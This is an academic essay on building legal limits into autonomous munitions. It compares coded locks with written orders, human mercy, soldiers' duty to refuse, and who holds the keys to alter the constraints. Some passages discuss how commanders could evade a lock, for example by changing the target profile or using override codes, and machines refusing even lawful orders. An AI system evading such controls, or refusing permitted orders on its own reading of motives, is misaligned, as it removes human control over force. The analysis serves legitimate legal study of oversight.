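Leenes and Lucivero (2015), in *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, distinguish rules that people impose on robots, rules that robots impose, and rules that designers place in robots. In the clinic example, these might be a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons, a guard robot that keeps vehicles away from the clinic, and the 100-metre condition in the munition. They also separate rules meant to influence people from rules meant to govern what robots do. For example, a street-cleaning robot has to follow traffic law, and a hospital robot should not interrupt a mourning family. They present regulation by design as a way to make robots comply, and explore it using automated cars.

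A street-cleaning machine doesn't choose whether to jump a red light, so building traffic law into it takes no choice away from it. The same is true of a munition. But a brigade uses the munition to carry out its own decisions, so a rule built into the weapon also limits the people who would otherwise have made those decisions.

Suppose that at half past two a tank stops on the road opposite the clinic, 60 metres away, and starts firing at the brigade's retreating infantry. The clinic moved its patients to another town that morning, which an officer has confirmed by telephone and checked against drone video. The commander and the legal adviser both conclude that a strike would be lawful, because the tank is a military objective and they expect almost no civilian harm. But the munition still carries the map it received at dawn. It measures 60 metres to the clinic and will not arm, so the commander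 cannot use it for an attack that both of them consider lawful.

The table compares this lock with a written order that sets the same distance.

| | Under a written order | With the locked condition |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Can ask headquarters for an exception, or order the strike and answer for it | Cannot attack the tank with this weapon |
| Legal adviser | Can advise that the order was not meant for an empty building | Can give the same advice, but it will not affect this strike |
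| Operator | Can launch, raise doubts or decline | Can report that the weapon will not arm |

The lock restricts only one of the brigade's weapons, so it may lead a determined commander to use a worse one. The commander could turn to artillery, for example, which IHL might also permit but which would scatter fragments over a wider area.

The commander may also be wrong, for example if a nurse stayed behind with two patients who were too ill to move. The brigade fitted the lock to stop commanders who are certain but mistaken, and it also stops those who are right because the munition has no means of distinguishing between them.

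### The case for removing the option

Few people value a soldier's opportunity to commit a war crime. If a design removes only that opportunity, the soldier loses no lawful option, and the people in the clinic are safer.

International law also needs such designs more than domestic law does. Molly Land points out in *Coding International Law* that it has no central body to enforce it, so its lawyers have long had to look for other means. She argues that they have neglected technology. Code works automatically and very efficiently, and it can constrain a state even more effectively than law can because it determines which actions are possible. Her examples are internet regulation and drones.

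Brownsword (2025), in *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, describes weaknesses of any system of rules. Lawyers can exploit vague wording, self-interested people can decide not to comply, and enforcement mostly comes after someone has broken the law. This delay is especially serious in war, where a court may convict the officer who ordered an attack on a hospital, but only years after the patients have died.

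People sometimes reject a safety device because it removes a choice. American regulators once wanted cars that would not move unless the occupants wore seat belts. As Brownsword recounts, the Department of Transportation estimated that the device would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries, but opponents saw it as an intrusion into a private space, and Congress sided with them in 1974. That objection is much weaker for the munition, because its lock protects other people, whereas the seat-belt device mainly protected drivers from their own choices. A state's warhead is also not a private space, and an officer who uses it exercises a public power.

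The lock's benefit still depends on what else it prevents. Suppose commanders in a campaign want to carry out 100 strikes within the no-strike distance and believe all are lawful, but ten are not. The lock prevents the ten unlawful strikes and the 90 lawful ones. A written order with exceptions would do better only if someone could identify the ten in time. The commanders have already failed to identify them, so that person would need to have better information or less at stake.

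### Losses from translation

Critics of built-in rules list several things that are lost when the commander no longer has a choice. Some of these losses come from translation, because the code doesn't exactly match the law, and others come from architecture, because nobody can depart from the code. We can separate the two by imagining code that perfectly matches IHL as the best lawyers understand it on the day of launch. Losses that would vanish with such code come from translation, and better code could reduce them, while any that would remain come from architecture.

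Open terms are interpreted mostly when the law is translated into code. According to Ződi and Bódig, Hildebrandt emphasises that modern law consists of written text. People have to interpret that text and can disagree about it, whereas code takes effect without anyone interpreting it at the time. Under a written order, the legal adviser can ask what "near the clinic" was meant to achieve. Once the term has been coded as 100 metres, that discussion is over before the mission starts.

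A defender of coded rules can reply that someone still interprets the term, and under better conditions. Engineers and lawyers can spend months deciding on the 100 metres, consulting doctors and testing the effects, while an officer under fire may have a few minutes. The experiments with student programmers show that this work can go badly, but better teams and methods can improve it. When lawyers change their view of what a term requires, the brigade can issue a new version of the code.

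Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, doubts that any code could match the law. The title refers to two distances he thinks military technology creates, between soldiers and their enemies and between soldiers and their own human failings. He argues that the second makes judgement mechanical, and that lawyers contribute to this when they treat law as something an algorithm could contain. He wants a law of war that depends on judgement in the particular situation, with room for emotion and imagination. This is partly a recommendation about how lawyers should understand the law, so it does not by itself prove that existing duties cannot be fully coded. But if this kind of judgement is part of what "excessive" means, better code will reduce what is lost in turning the law into code but never eliminate it.

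The lock stops the commander from making exceptions for unforeseen cases, but this removes a lawful option only where the code is stricter than the law, as the 100-metre limit is. If the code matched the law perfectly, it would permit every lawful strike, and the commander would need no exception to attack the tank. A lock that enforced only the prohibition on attacking civilians who are taking no part in the fighting would also remove no lawful option, because IHL allows no exception to that prohibition, however unusual the circumstances.

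Engineers can reduce this loss by adding the exceptions they foresee, but not those that nobody has thought of. For example, a signed message that the clinic has closed could lift the limit around it. But suppose the clinic is still open, and its staff radio the brigade to ask it to destroy an enemy vehicle 80 metres away, because the vehicle is jamming the signals that ambulance drivers use to find them. The staff want the brigade to ignore a limit meant to protect their clinic. A written order could have the same gap, but an officer could recognise the problem and ask for permission to fire. When the limit is locked into the weapon, the officer can no longer correct the rule in this way.

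A language model might recognise the exception too, if engineers let it decide when the limit applies. The munition might then help the clinic, but the limit would no longer be a lock, because software that can make good exceptions can also make bad ones. This solution therefore gives up the strong form of the proposal.

Public reasons do not fit neatly into either category. People can read a treaty and ask an officer who orders a strike to justify it in the treaty's terms. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed publication among the eight principles that make a system of rules law, and Brownsword (2016), in *Technological management and the rule of law*, asks whether those principles could apply where technology does the regulating. The brigade has a strong motive not to publish the 100-metre limit, because an enemy could exploit it. Armies keep many written rules of engagement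 secret for the same reason. The brigade would still have this motive if the code were perfect or the lock were removed.

Code may even make judgments easier to review for people who have access to it, because they can read a coded ratio and object to it, while an officer's sense of what counts as "excessive" is not written down. But outsiders can see less. Land warns that regulation by technology is invisible, and can therefore shield a state from the diplomatic and public pressure that might otherwise make it comply. A foreign government can protest against an order to strike near hospitals if it learns of the order, but a number in a configuration file is harder to learn about, and few diplomats would understand what it meant.

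### Losses from architecture

Even perfect code would remove a chance to argue about what the law requires. Before a planned strike, a legal adviser or an intelligence officer can tell the commander that the plan is unlawful, and the commander has to answer or give way. After a strike, a court or commission may examine the decision. In Ződi and Bódig's account of traditional law, such disputes gradually adjust what the rules mean. If the code keeps a munition from arming, there is no strike for a court to examine, and so no judgment on whether 100 metres was too far.

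The best reply is that legal theorists overrate courts. Ződi and Bódig think these theorists pay too much attention to disputes and too little to legislators and regulators, who make most modern law. This reply is even stronger for war, since hardly any targeting decisions reach a court and civilians near a target have never taken part in the planning. People can also argue about the 100 metres while the engineers are choosing it, when there is more time and no fighting. Hildebrandt wants designers to go further and give the technology built-in ways to contest a decision. For the munition, this could mean giving clinic staff a way to correct the map and recording every blocked strike for a legal board to review each month.

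These measures would recover a good deal, but the argument would take place before or after the decision to strike, not while it is being made. People disputing a design can only argue about strikes in general, while the adviser in the command post can point to this tank and this empty building. If the board agrees a month later that the commander was right, its decision may improve the next version of the rule, but it will be too late to help the infantry on the road.

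The lock ends the dispute only over strikes that it blocks. If the munition hits a tank 110 metres from the clinic and kills a patient, people can still contest the decision to launch. Commanders are the people most likely to complain about blocked strikes, so pressure to revise the limit will tend to come from those who want it smaller.

Customary law depends on choices too. It forms when states act in a certain way and believe the law requires them to. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that refraining from an act is evidence of custom only if states refrain because they feel a duty to do so. Suppose a brigade's munitions block 1,000 strikes near clinics. No officer considered the law and held back on any of those occasions. The state's only relevant choice was to fit the lock, and it may have done that to reassure an ally or save ammunition rather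 than out of a sense of legal duty.

A single design choice may still be better evidence of customary IHL than a thousand decisions by officers to hold fire, because outsiders rarely learn the reasons for those decisions. A state can announce that it built the limit because it considers the limit legally required, and other states can agree or object. Lawyers already rely heavily on military manuals and official statements to establish customary IHL, and design rules could serve the same purpose if states published them with their legal reasons. But the motive for keeping the 100 metres secret applies here too, and secret practice contributes little to custom.

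Some rules also develop without anyone issuing them, among people who repeatedly face the same problem. *The regulatory environment* describes how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in the Dutch city of Drachten began to behave more responsibly and communicate with one another after the city removed its traffic signs, parking meters and parking spaces. Drivers whose cars could not break traffic rules would have had no such habits to develop. The comparison with war is limited, because the drivers in Drachten all wanted to avoid a crash, while enemies are trying to harm each other. Still, opposing forces sometimes develop shared restraints, such as pauses to collect the wounded, but only if each can see that the other is choosing to hold back. An enemy who knows that a munition cannot fire near a clinic has no reason to interpret the lack of fire there as an offer of mutual restraint.

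The last thing said to be lost is a visible violation for which someone can be held responsible. When a soldier shoots at an ambulance, other people can call it a crime, and a trial publicly confirms the rule. Even excuses can have this effect. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception within the rule, it confirms the rule more than it weakens it.

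IHL exists to protect people, not to produce trials, so if a lock prevents an attack on an ambulance, the missing trial is no loss. But the lock can fail, for example because the recogniser labels the ambulance as a troop carrier. The log will then show that the strike passed every test. The army may call it a malfunction and order an update, and nobody will defend the strike in legal terms because nobody claims to have chosen it. Kalpouzos argues that criminal law makes no sense in war without the assumption that each soldier keeps an individual sense of humanity, and he expects mechanised judgement to weaken responsibility for that judgement. Ződi and Bódig would look for the responsible person among those who designed, approved or controlled the system, and a later section considers who that should be.

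### A default that forces people to explain

Land supports using code for enforcement but considers it an extremely poor substitute for IHL and human rights law. These laws often require people to weigh values against each other, and code is unsuited to that because it works automatically, which is also what makes it so effective. She proposes using code to bring out the information that a human decision needs, and borrows the information-forcing penalty default from contract law. This is a term that applies unless the parties agree otherwise, and lawmakers choose one that a well-informed party will dislike. To get a better term, that party has to reveal what it knows.

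The munition could be set by default not to arm within 100 metres of the clinic. The commander could lift this restriction for one strike by entering the evidence that the patients have gone, the expected harm and the legal adviser's opinion. The system would send this record to headquarters at once and keep it for later investigators. Arkin's two-person override, by contrast, doesn't require operators to supply the facts that might justify the strike.

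With a default of this kind, the adviser could again interpret the limit, the commander could make an exception for an empty building, and both would leave reasons that others could contest. But the brigade would lose the guarantee, because an officer could enter false evidence and carry out the strike. A hurried officer might also paste in the same paragraph every time. *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* describes the general problem that people recognise the benefits of governing by technology but remain attached to the human element it displaces.

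The brigade could lock the prohibitions to which IHL allows no exception, such as the ban on attacking people who have surrendered, and use defaults for limits it has added itself, such as the 100 metres. Locking the first kind would remove no lawful option if the lock worked perfectly. But the munition can easily measure 100 metres and cannot reliably recognise a surrender. The limits that are easiest to lock are therefore often the ones where people have the best reasons to want an exception.

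## The freedom not to fire and the refusal of unlawful orders

Perfect locks would stop a weapon from carrying out any attack that IHL forbids, but they wouldn't determine whether it carries out the attacks that IHL allows. A soldier with a lawful target in his sights may still decide not to shoot. In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that war loses something important when nobody can make that decision. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can follow IHL at least as well as people do.

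### From permission to a harsher war

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never commands them.
2. People who may lawfully attack sometimes hold back.
3. An autonomous weapon that follows the law exactly uses the whole permission.
4. Replacing people with such weapons could therefore make war harsher, even if nobody breaks the law.

Lawyers do not dispute that the law of war allows an army to attack enemy soldiers while they sleep, bathe or eat, but does not require it to. Shany and Shereshevsky see this permission as a compromise with the reality of war that leaves each side free to use less force than the law allows.

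For the second premise, they turn to stories about "naked soldiers" collected by the philosopher Michael Walzer. In one, George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed man run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands, and did not fire. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot "Fascists", but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". He also admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, so mercy was not his only reason.

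The third premise depends on how people instruct the weapon. It holds for Arkin's governor, under which no attack is optional, so the officer who writes the orders turns IHL's permission to attack into a command. Different orders could spare more targets.

In a hypothetical campaign that illustrates what "harsher" might mean, the enemy has 200 armoured carriers, all lawful targets. Human crews spare a quarter of them and strike 150, with 0.3 expected civilian deaths per strike, or 45 in total. Munitions strike all 200, with 0.2 expected civilian deaths per strike, or 40 in total. Civilians are slightly safer, but the soldiers in 50 more carriers come under attack. If the munitions' rate were 0.25, expected civilian deaths would rise to 50, more than with human crews, even though each strike would still be more precise.

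### Choice as part of dignity

Shany and Shereshevsky also make an argument from human dignity, which does not depend on how many people die. They take dignity to include some control over one's own life, and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as part author of that life. A soldier who can refuse to fire keeps some of this control even in battle, and the person he is aiming at can hope that he will refuse. Once a weapon takes the last step by itself, they argue, neither the person who launched it nor the person it is about to kill can reasonably believe that the outcome might change.

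They base this argument on a soldier's freedom to choose, not on compassion, because soldiers also feel anger and hatred. Even a soldier who holds his fire on a whim exercises the freedom they want to protect.

Engineers could program the munition to spare one lawful target in ten at random. The outcome would stay open until the last moment, and the crew of a carrier could hope to be spared, but hardly anyone would think that a random number had respected their dignity. Respecting it seems to require that a person consider them and decide whether to fire. That brings human motives, including bad ones, back into the argument.

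Shany and Shereshevsky require that a person be able to intervene at some point during the engagement. The munition on the road meets this requirement while its radio link works, but not when it flies behind a hill and loses the link. Software that recommends targets to an officer also meets it, because the officer keeps the formal ability to say no. Surprisingly, then, an officer with twenty seconds to approve a target has the choice that matters, but an officer who spends a day deciding whether to launch the munition does not once the link fails. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that courts hold soldiers criminally responsible even for decisions made under heavy pressure. That is a good reason to say the hurried officer still chooses, but it applies equally to the officer who launches the munition.

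### Looking for a legal basis

No rule of IHL expressly requires that a person keep this choice. Shany and Shereshevsky look first to the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that refers to "the laws of humanity" where treaties are silent, but they are wary of relying on it. In 2009 the ICRC used the principles of humanity and military necessity to argue that armies must use the least harmful means even against some lawful targets, and important states and commentators rejected this. Lawyers who stretch the principle of humanity may also encourage others to stretch the principle of military necessity, which could justify more harm.

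Shany and Shereshevsky find stronger support in human rights law. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, issued General Comment 36 on the right to life. It advises states not to develop or operate autonomous weapons unless they have established that using them conforms with that right. In battle, IHL normally takes priority over human rights law because it is the more specific law (*lex specialis*). But IHL has few rules on privacy, and some lawyers already apply human rights law to privacy in wartime. Shany and Shereshevsky propose also applying human rights law to the dignity of people whom a machine may kill.

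They concede that the existence of this duty is in doubt and would prefer a new treaty rule. They also accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh the loss of choice. In practice they ask only that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon show, ideally in its legal review, that the weapon would improve compliance enough to make up for that loss.

### What people do with the freedom

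Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that arguments of this kind compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps bad emotions under control. He also thinks they describe an older kind of war. A bombardier at 25,000 feet or a rocket crew fifty miles from its target cannot see the individual people they are attacking. If killing is wrong unless the killer could have taken pity on the victim at the last moment, then much of modern warfare is wrong too.

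Human choice also leads to cruelty. Heller cites the Early Warning Project, which listed 20 conflict locations where people were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Soldiers who break the law often do so to kill people it protects, and a weapon with a working lock could not be used this way. Heller adds that compassion does not prevent mistakes, and cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. This point responds to the argument that compassion protects civilians, but not to Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, which concerns correctly identified enemy soldiers.

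Mercy towards enemy soldiers can also do harm. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather in full view, and frightened him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller agrees with the sergeant that the decision was not obviously right. The German may have gone on to kill other people, and an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose, which is bad if it is defending its country against an aggressor.

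Nobody knows how often soldiers hold their fire. Heller writes that nearly 90 per cent will kill when the law entitles them to, but the figure comes second-hand from a claim that 90 per cent of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy. Those who shot did not necessarily kill anyone, and they may have held back on other occasions. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than about a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in the Second World War, but later historians doubted that he ever collected the data. Neither figure gives the share of lawful opportunities to fire that soldiers let pass. That share was a quarter in the invented campaign, but if it is really one in a hundred, perfect compliance would add only two strikes to the 198 that human crews would make.

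### Restraint written in advance

Engineers can also write restraint into the weapon. The brigade has already done so by leaving lorries out of the target profile, although IHL may permit attacks on some of them. It could add a rule that spares carriers driving away from the fighting. A rule like this would still work at night or when the operator had lost a friend that morning. According to Schieman's summary, Arkin thought engineers could program robots to behave more conservatively than soldiers.

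Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon that held back in this way would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build one. They seem to have in mind a machine that imitates human behaviour. Coding stricter rules of engagement into a weapon would require much less, and would reduce the number of strikes whether or not the weapon behaved like a soldier.

A preset rule is still different from mercy. Orwell spared a particular man because of something he noticed about him, whereas the officer who writes a rule about retreating carriers has nobody particular in mind and may never learn whom it saved. Abolishing the death penalty differs from pardoning a condemned prisoner in the same way, because it saves his life without anyone making a decision about him in particular.

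The officer also could not list everything that might move a soldier to pity. Nobody would think to include men who are holding up their trousers. Mercy is hard to exploit partly because nobody can count on it. If the list did include such men and the enemy found out, enemy messengers would hold up their trousers when they crossed open ground.

Mercy is unfair when it depends on how a man looks. A man who looks ridiculous lives, while an equally harmless man who doesn't is killed, and soldiers may find it easier to pity people who look like themselves. A rule would treat both men alike. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016) makes the opposite complaint, that a decision fixed in advance by an algorithm is arbitrary. It draws on administrative law, which expects officials who hold power over individuals to exercise proper discretion. Both mercy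 and rules can be arbitrary, because mercy can treat like cases differently and a rule can ignore what is unusual about a particular case.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh would prefer the rule. He describes robots as potentially perfect administrators and enforcers of law, free of human bias and weakness of will. This ideal is attractive for prohibitions but offers little guidance about permissions. A weapon complies with IHL whether it attacks a lawful target or leaves it alone, so someone still has to decide how much of the permission to use.

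Preset restraint could therefore save as many enemy soldiers as mercy does, and possibly more, but headquarters can delete a rule in an afternoon, while changing the scruples of a thousand soldiers would be much harder. Preset restraint and mercy can also work together, because a filter that blocks unlawful strikes doesn't stop an operator from calling off a lawful one. Arkin's design lets one person do that without giving a reason. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is thus an objection to sending the munition where nobody can recall it, and a much weaker objection to building legal limits into it.

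### The soldier's duty to refuse

Sometimes a soldier has a duty not to fire. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* sets out the customary rule that every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one that a person of ordinary understanding would immediately recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Someone who obeys such an order cannot use it as a defence. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, a superior's order can excuse a soldier only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

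Refusing a lawful order is also an offence, for which a British soldier can go to prison for up to ten years. Soldiers who are unsure if an order is lawful risk punishment whether they obey or refuse. States differ on which orders soldiers may refuse. Under American and British doctrine, this depends on whether the order is lawful. German doctrine also lets soldiers refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose.

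Grimal and Pollard compare two officers who objected to the Iraq war. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy in 2006 because he thought the war illegal. American courts would not consider that argument, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major had refused to work on a computer project that might have supported the same war. The Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in 2005, relying on his freedom of conscience. Both cases were about whether going to war was legal, not about an order to attack civilians, but they show that a soldier can know little beforehand about whether a court will support him.

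There is little evidence on whether soldiers would refuse unlawful orders. According to UMass Amherst (2025), its Human Security Lab polled 818 active-duty American service members and found that 80 per cent understood their duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders. The poll did not measure whether they would actually disobey, which Charli Carpenter, the lab's director, calls "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. In an article published by Minnesota Lawyer (2025), the researchers note that the military conditions troops to obey and does not train them in legal nuances. Some analysts doubt that troops would recognise a manifestly unlawful order. Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) recounts that Senator Elissa Slotkin had heard from serving troops who worried about their own liability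 for American military actions in the Caribbean.

Heller argues that soldiers carry out illegal orders far more often than they refuse them, citing the number of civilians whom soldiers deliberately murder. He may be right, but the inference is weak. Unlike a massacre, a refused order may leave no trace, and some soldiers murder civilians without any order.

### A weapon that refuses

Critics of autonomous weapons worry that a machine without values would carry out any order. Heller replies that engineers could program the basic rules of IHL so that no operator or commander could override them. The weapon would then not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, even if ordered to, and unlike a soldier, it could not be pressured into doing so.

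However, one of the designs he cites, Arkin's, lets two people together change the stored rules. Whether locking the rules amounts to disobedience therefore depends on who can unlock them.

Suppose two munitions carry the same rule against striking a clinic. The commander has a code that lifts the rule on the second munition but has no way to lift it on the first. Furious at losing a platoon, the commander orders a strike on the clinic because enemy wounded are inside. The first munition does not arm, but the second arms as soon as the commander enters the code. The second munition's lock therefore restrains everyone in the brigade except the commander.

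The second munition may even remove an existing check. Suppose an unlawful strike needs the help of five soldiers, each with a one-in-ten chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 41 per cent. With a single operator it falls to 10 per cent, and with a munition that the commander can unlock and launch alone it falls to zero. Real soldiers influence one another, and a commander can often replace one who refuses, so the figures only illustrate how the check weakens. Arkin's rule that a second person must approve an override restores part of the check, provided that person is willing to refuse a superior.

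Even the first munition cannot refuse in the way a soldier can. A soldier ordered to kill prisoners knows from the words of the order that it is criminal. The munition receives only a search area, an hour and a target profile. A commander who wants the prisoners dead can add lorries to the profile and send the munition to the road where a lorry is carrying them. Unless its cameras can recognise prisoners, the munition has no basis for refusing. A language model could read the order itself, but the check would then depend on learned refusals, which are unreliable.

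Grimal and Pollard want future machines to go further. Under their "robot rules of engagement", several systems would each check one aspect of an order. Some would assess whether it complied with IHL. Others would look for human failings behind it, such as revenge, and the machine would reject even a lawful order if they found any. This would give machines something like the German soldier's wider freedom to refuse, but it depends on software being able to detect a commander's motives.

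They compare the idea to the systems that stop an aircraft from stalling when a pilot makes a mistake. They acknowledge that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. A weapon that wrongly detected revenge and refused to fire could leave infantry without support while a tank was firing at them. Their most extreme case is a machine that refuses to launch a nuclear weapon. It might prevent a catastrophic mistake, but a government that relies on nuclear deterrence has an obvious reason not to install it. Commanders have a similar but weaker reason to want the code for any lock on their weapons.

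A soldier who refuses an unlawful order can also report it, persuade the rest of the crew to refuse, or testify at a trial. The munition only fails to arm, and the commander can use artillery instead. Other people will learn of the blocked strike only if the munition's log goes to someone outside that commander's control.

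## Who writes, approves and can remove the constraints

A developer builds a limit such as the 100 metres around the clinic, a legal reviewer approves the weapon, a commander sets the values for a mission, and whoever controls the updates can change or delete the limit. IHL places most of its duties on the commander and almost none on the developer, although the developer may make the most important choice.

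### The developer

Article 36 binds states, and IHL does not require manufacturers to make products that comply with it. An employee who knowingly helps someone commit a war crime can be guilty of a war crime, but an engineer who is only careless normally is not. Any wider duty must come from national law or the contract. If a defence ministry orders a munition that "respects the law of war" without specifying a distance, someone at the company will choose one, perhaps by checking how many test targets the munition loses at each setting.

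Tim McFarland, an Australian legal scholar, regards programming as a form of human control. On this view, a weapon that picks a target without asking anyone is still following instructions people gave it earlier. Autonomy changes who exercises control and when. This is a good answer to the claim that no human controls a machine's choice, but it also means that the engineer who typed "100" controls part of every strike from an office outside the chain of command, perhaps years beforehand. Engineers have less control over a learned recogniser, because they choose its training images but not the parameters that result.

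The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), by Gerald Mako, is the first of several posts on how the defence industries of the United States, China, Europe and Israel deal with IHL. Mako uses "compliance by design" to mean three practices: reviewing a weapon before it enters service, turning legal rules into technical safeguards such as geofences and abort mechanisms, and keeping records that show reviewers how the law affected the design. He thinks human oversight at the moment of use cannot fully make up for a system whose design makes distinction unreliable.

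His American examples come from the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which the US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly beside crewed ones. In April 2026 the Air Force asked for nearly $1 billion to buy the first batch.

- Anduril's Lattice combines sensor data from a team of aircraft, breaks an operator's instruction into tasks and proposes actions.
- Shield AI's Hivemind can react to events during a mission, while independent monitors keep the aircraft within preset limits.
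- Collins Aerospace's Sidekick carries out commands from an operator on the ground, who can intervene at any time. It completed a four-hour test flight in February 2026.

Mako says that Lattice and Hivemind do not authorise lethal force on their own, so in this configuration they do not fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. He calls all three systems "human-on-the-loop", a phrase that often describes a machine that acts unless a person stops it, which is much less restrictive than a machine that waits for approval. A reviewer would need to check the code to see what happens if the operator does nothing for ten seconds.

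Mako describes no test in which any of these systems refused an unlawful target. He also writes that Lattice's display satisfies the duty of precautions by letting commanders confirm a target and estimate the harm. That is too generous, because a clear display can show a wrong label, and the commander may have no time to question it. He is more cautious in the Lieber Institute's second post, where he warns that an operator supervising several aircraft at once may not keep exercising real judgement.

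### The reviewer

Article 36 requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful, but it prescribes no procedure. States decide who carries out the review, which tests the weapon must pass, how many errors are acceptable, and whether to publish anything. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol ties the review to the weapon's normal or expected use, so a state need not anticipate every misuse. If the manufacturer expected a munition to be used in open country, reviewers might approve it without considering its use on a road past a clinic.

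The United States is outside the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 edition, adds rules for autonomous weapons:

- The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further instructions.
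- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt.
- After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. A variant whose algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from the approved version may need a new senior review.

The directive's rule on time and area comes close to requiring a built-in limit. It would cover the munition's one-hour limit and its restriction to a stretch of road, but it doesn't require a filter that recognises ambulances. The directive also partly settles when an update creates a new weapon, though someone in the department still has to judge what counts as a substantial difference.

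The directive is internal policy, so the Department of Defense can rewrite it without asking Congress. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so two officials could approve very different designs under the same text. The directive does not replace the legal review, and IHL still applies after a waiver.

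Reviewers may also lack access to the software. Mako notes that many commercial programs rely on proprietary algorithms, which limits how thoroughly a government can examine them. The reviewers could show the munition's recogniser thousands of pictures and count its mistakes, but they couldn't learn that the training set contained no tent hospitals unless the company told them. A ministry can prevent this by requiring access to the training data in the purchase contract, because access is far harder to get after signing.

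### The commander

Commanders have duties in attack and must also prevent their soldiers from breaking the law. No treaty specifies which weapon settings a commander may change. A force's own orders usually settle that, and a brigade may not relax a limit set by a higher headquarters.

Engineers can build the same hierarchy into the software. Suppose the ministry sets a minimum distance of 50 metres from any clinic, the brigade sets 100, and the operator can add more but not subtract. The munition then applies

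distance = max(ministry's limit, brigade's limit, operator's limit).

This would let the brigade attack the tank that stopped 60 metres from the evacuated clinic by lowering its own limit to 50 metres, while the ministry's limit stayed in place. The software would permit only target types that appear on every level's list, so a commander who added lorries to kill the prisoners inside one would still be blocked if the ministry had left lorries out.

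The drawback is that the ministry's limit has to be loose enough for situations its staff can't foresee. With a minimum of 50 metres, a commander who wrongly believes the patients have been evacuated can also attack the tank, and only the brigade's judgement protects the patients.

### Who holds the key

Anyone with the secret key that signs the munition's rules can replace them. If the manufacturer holds the key, an army may have to ask the company for changes during a battle, and a foreign supplier's government could forbid the company to help. If the commander holds it, the lock cannot stop the commander from changing the rules. The ministry's legal reviewers could hold it instead. They are further from the fighting and already know what they approved, but they would be too slow to sign a new map of clinics every morning.

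It makes sense to sign the map and the rules with separate keys. Headquarters could sign the map, which changes daily and expires, and the reviewers could sign the rules. Deleting a rule could require an additional signature from someone outside the operational chain of command, such as a military lawyer whose promotion doesn't depend on the commander. International humanitarian law doesn't require any such arrangement.

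Even the best arrangement restrains a state's soldiers more than the state itself. A government can order its reviewers to sign a looser rule, replace them if they refuse, or buy a different munition. It also has legitimate reasons to change the rules, such as adding a new protective emblem. Preventing a government from removing a limit would require an outside body able to inspect the weapon, and states have not created one for autonomous weapons.

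### Three vendors' programs in one flight

A limit can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. The US Air Force owns a set of standard interfaces, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so that it does not have to depend on one company for both an aircraft and the software that flies it. A program that follows the standard can exchange data and commands with any aircraft that also follows it.

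In February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury switched between two software programs, Hivemind and Lattice, in mid-flight and completed the same mission points under each. Mako reports that the three programs on the Talon IQ flight in April were Applied Intuition's Acuity, Accelint's mission software and Northrop Grumman's own Prism.

Suppose the munition on the road could switch programs like this, and the engineers had put the 100-metre limit inside the first vendor's program. Switching would remove the limit unless the next vendor's program had one too. Even then, the two limits might differ. Suppose the first program measures from the clinic's wall and the second from the centre of the building, 15 metres further back. A tank 90 metres from the wall is then too close under the first program, but 105 metres away, and so outside the limit, under the second.

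The engineers could instead store the limit in the mission data that every program receives. Every program would then have the same number, but each would still have to read it correctly and stay within it. A separate checker in the aircraft itself, like the reference monitor on the munition's arming circuit, would be more secure because it would apply the same test to a fire command from any program.

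The checker would also need its own memory. If an operator forbids an attack one second before a new program takes over, and only the outgoing program has recorded the order, the new program may carry out the attack. Similarly, if there is a limit on total expected civilian deaths, a new program that started its count at zero could allow the full number again.

This works well for positions, times and orders to stop, but a label such as "ambulance" may come from the vendor's recogniser, which changes with the program. The government would have to supply a common recogniser or require every vendor's recogniser to pass the same tests.

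It would also have to review each pairing of program and aircraft type. Three programs and four types of aircraft make 12 pairings, and an update to one program changes four of them. If each vendor updates its program monthly, reviewers face 144 changed pairings a year. A fixed checker in the aircraft would reduce the work on each pairing, because reviewers would not have to establish again that the position limit holds. Mako thinks the shared architecture helps legal review because it produces comparable records from different vendors. He does not report that the standard itself contains any legal constraint.

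### Anthropic's two limits

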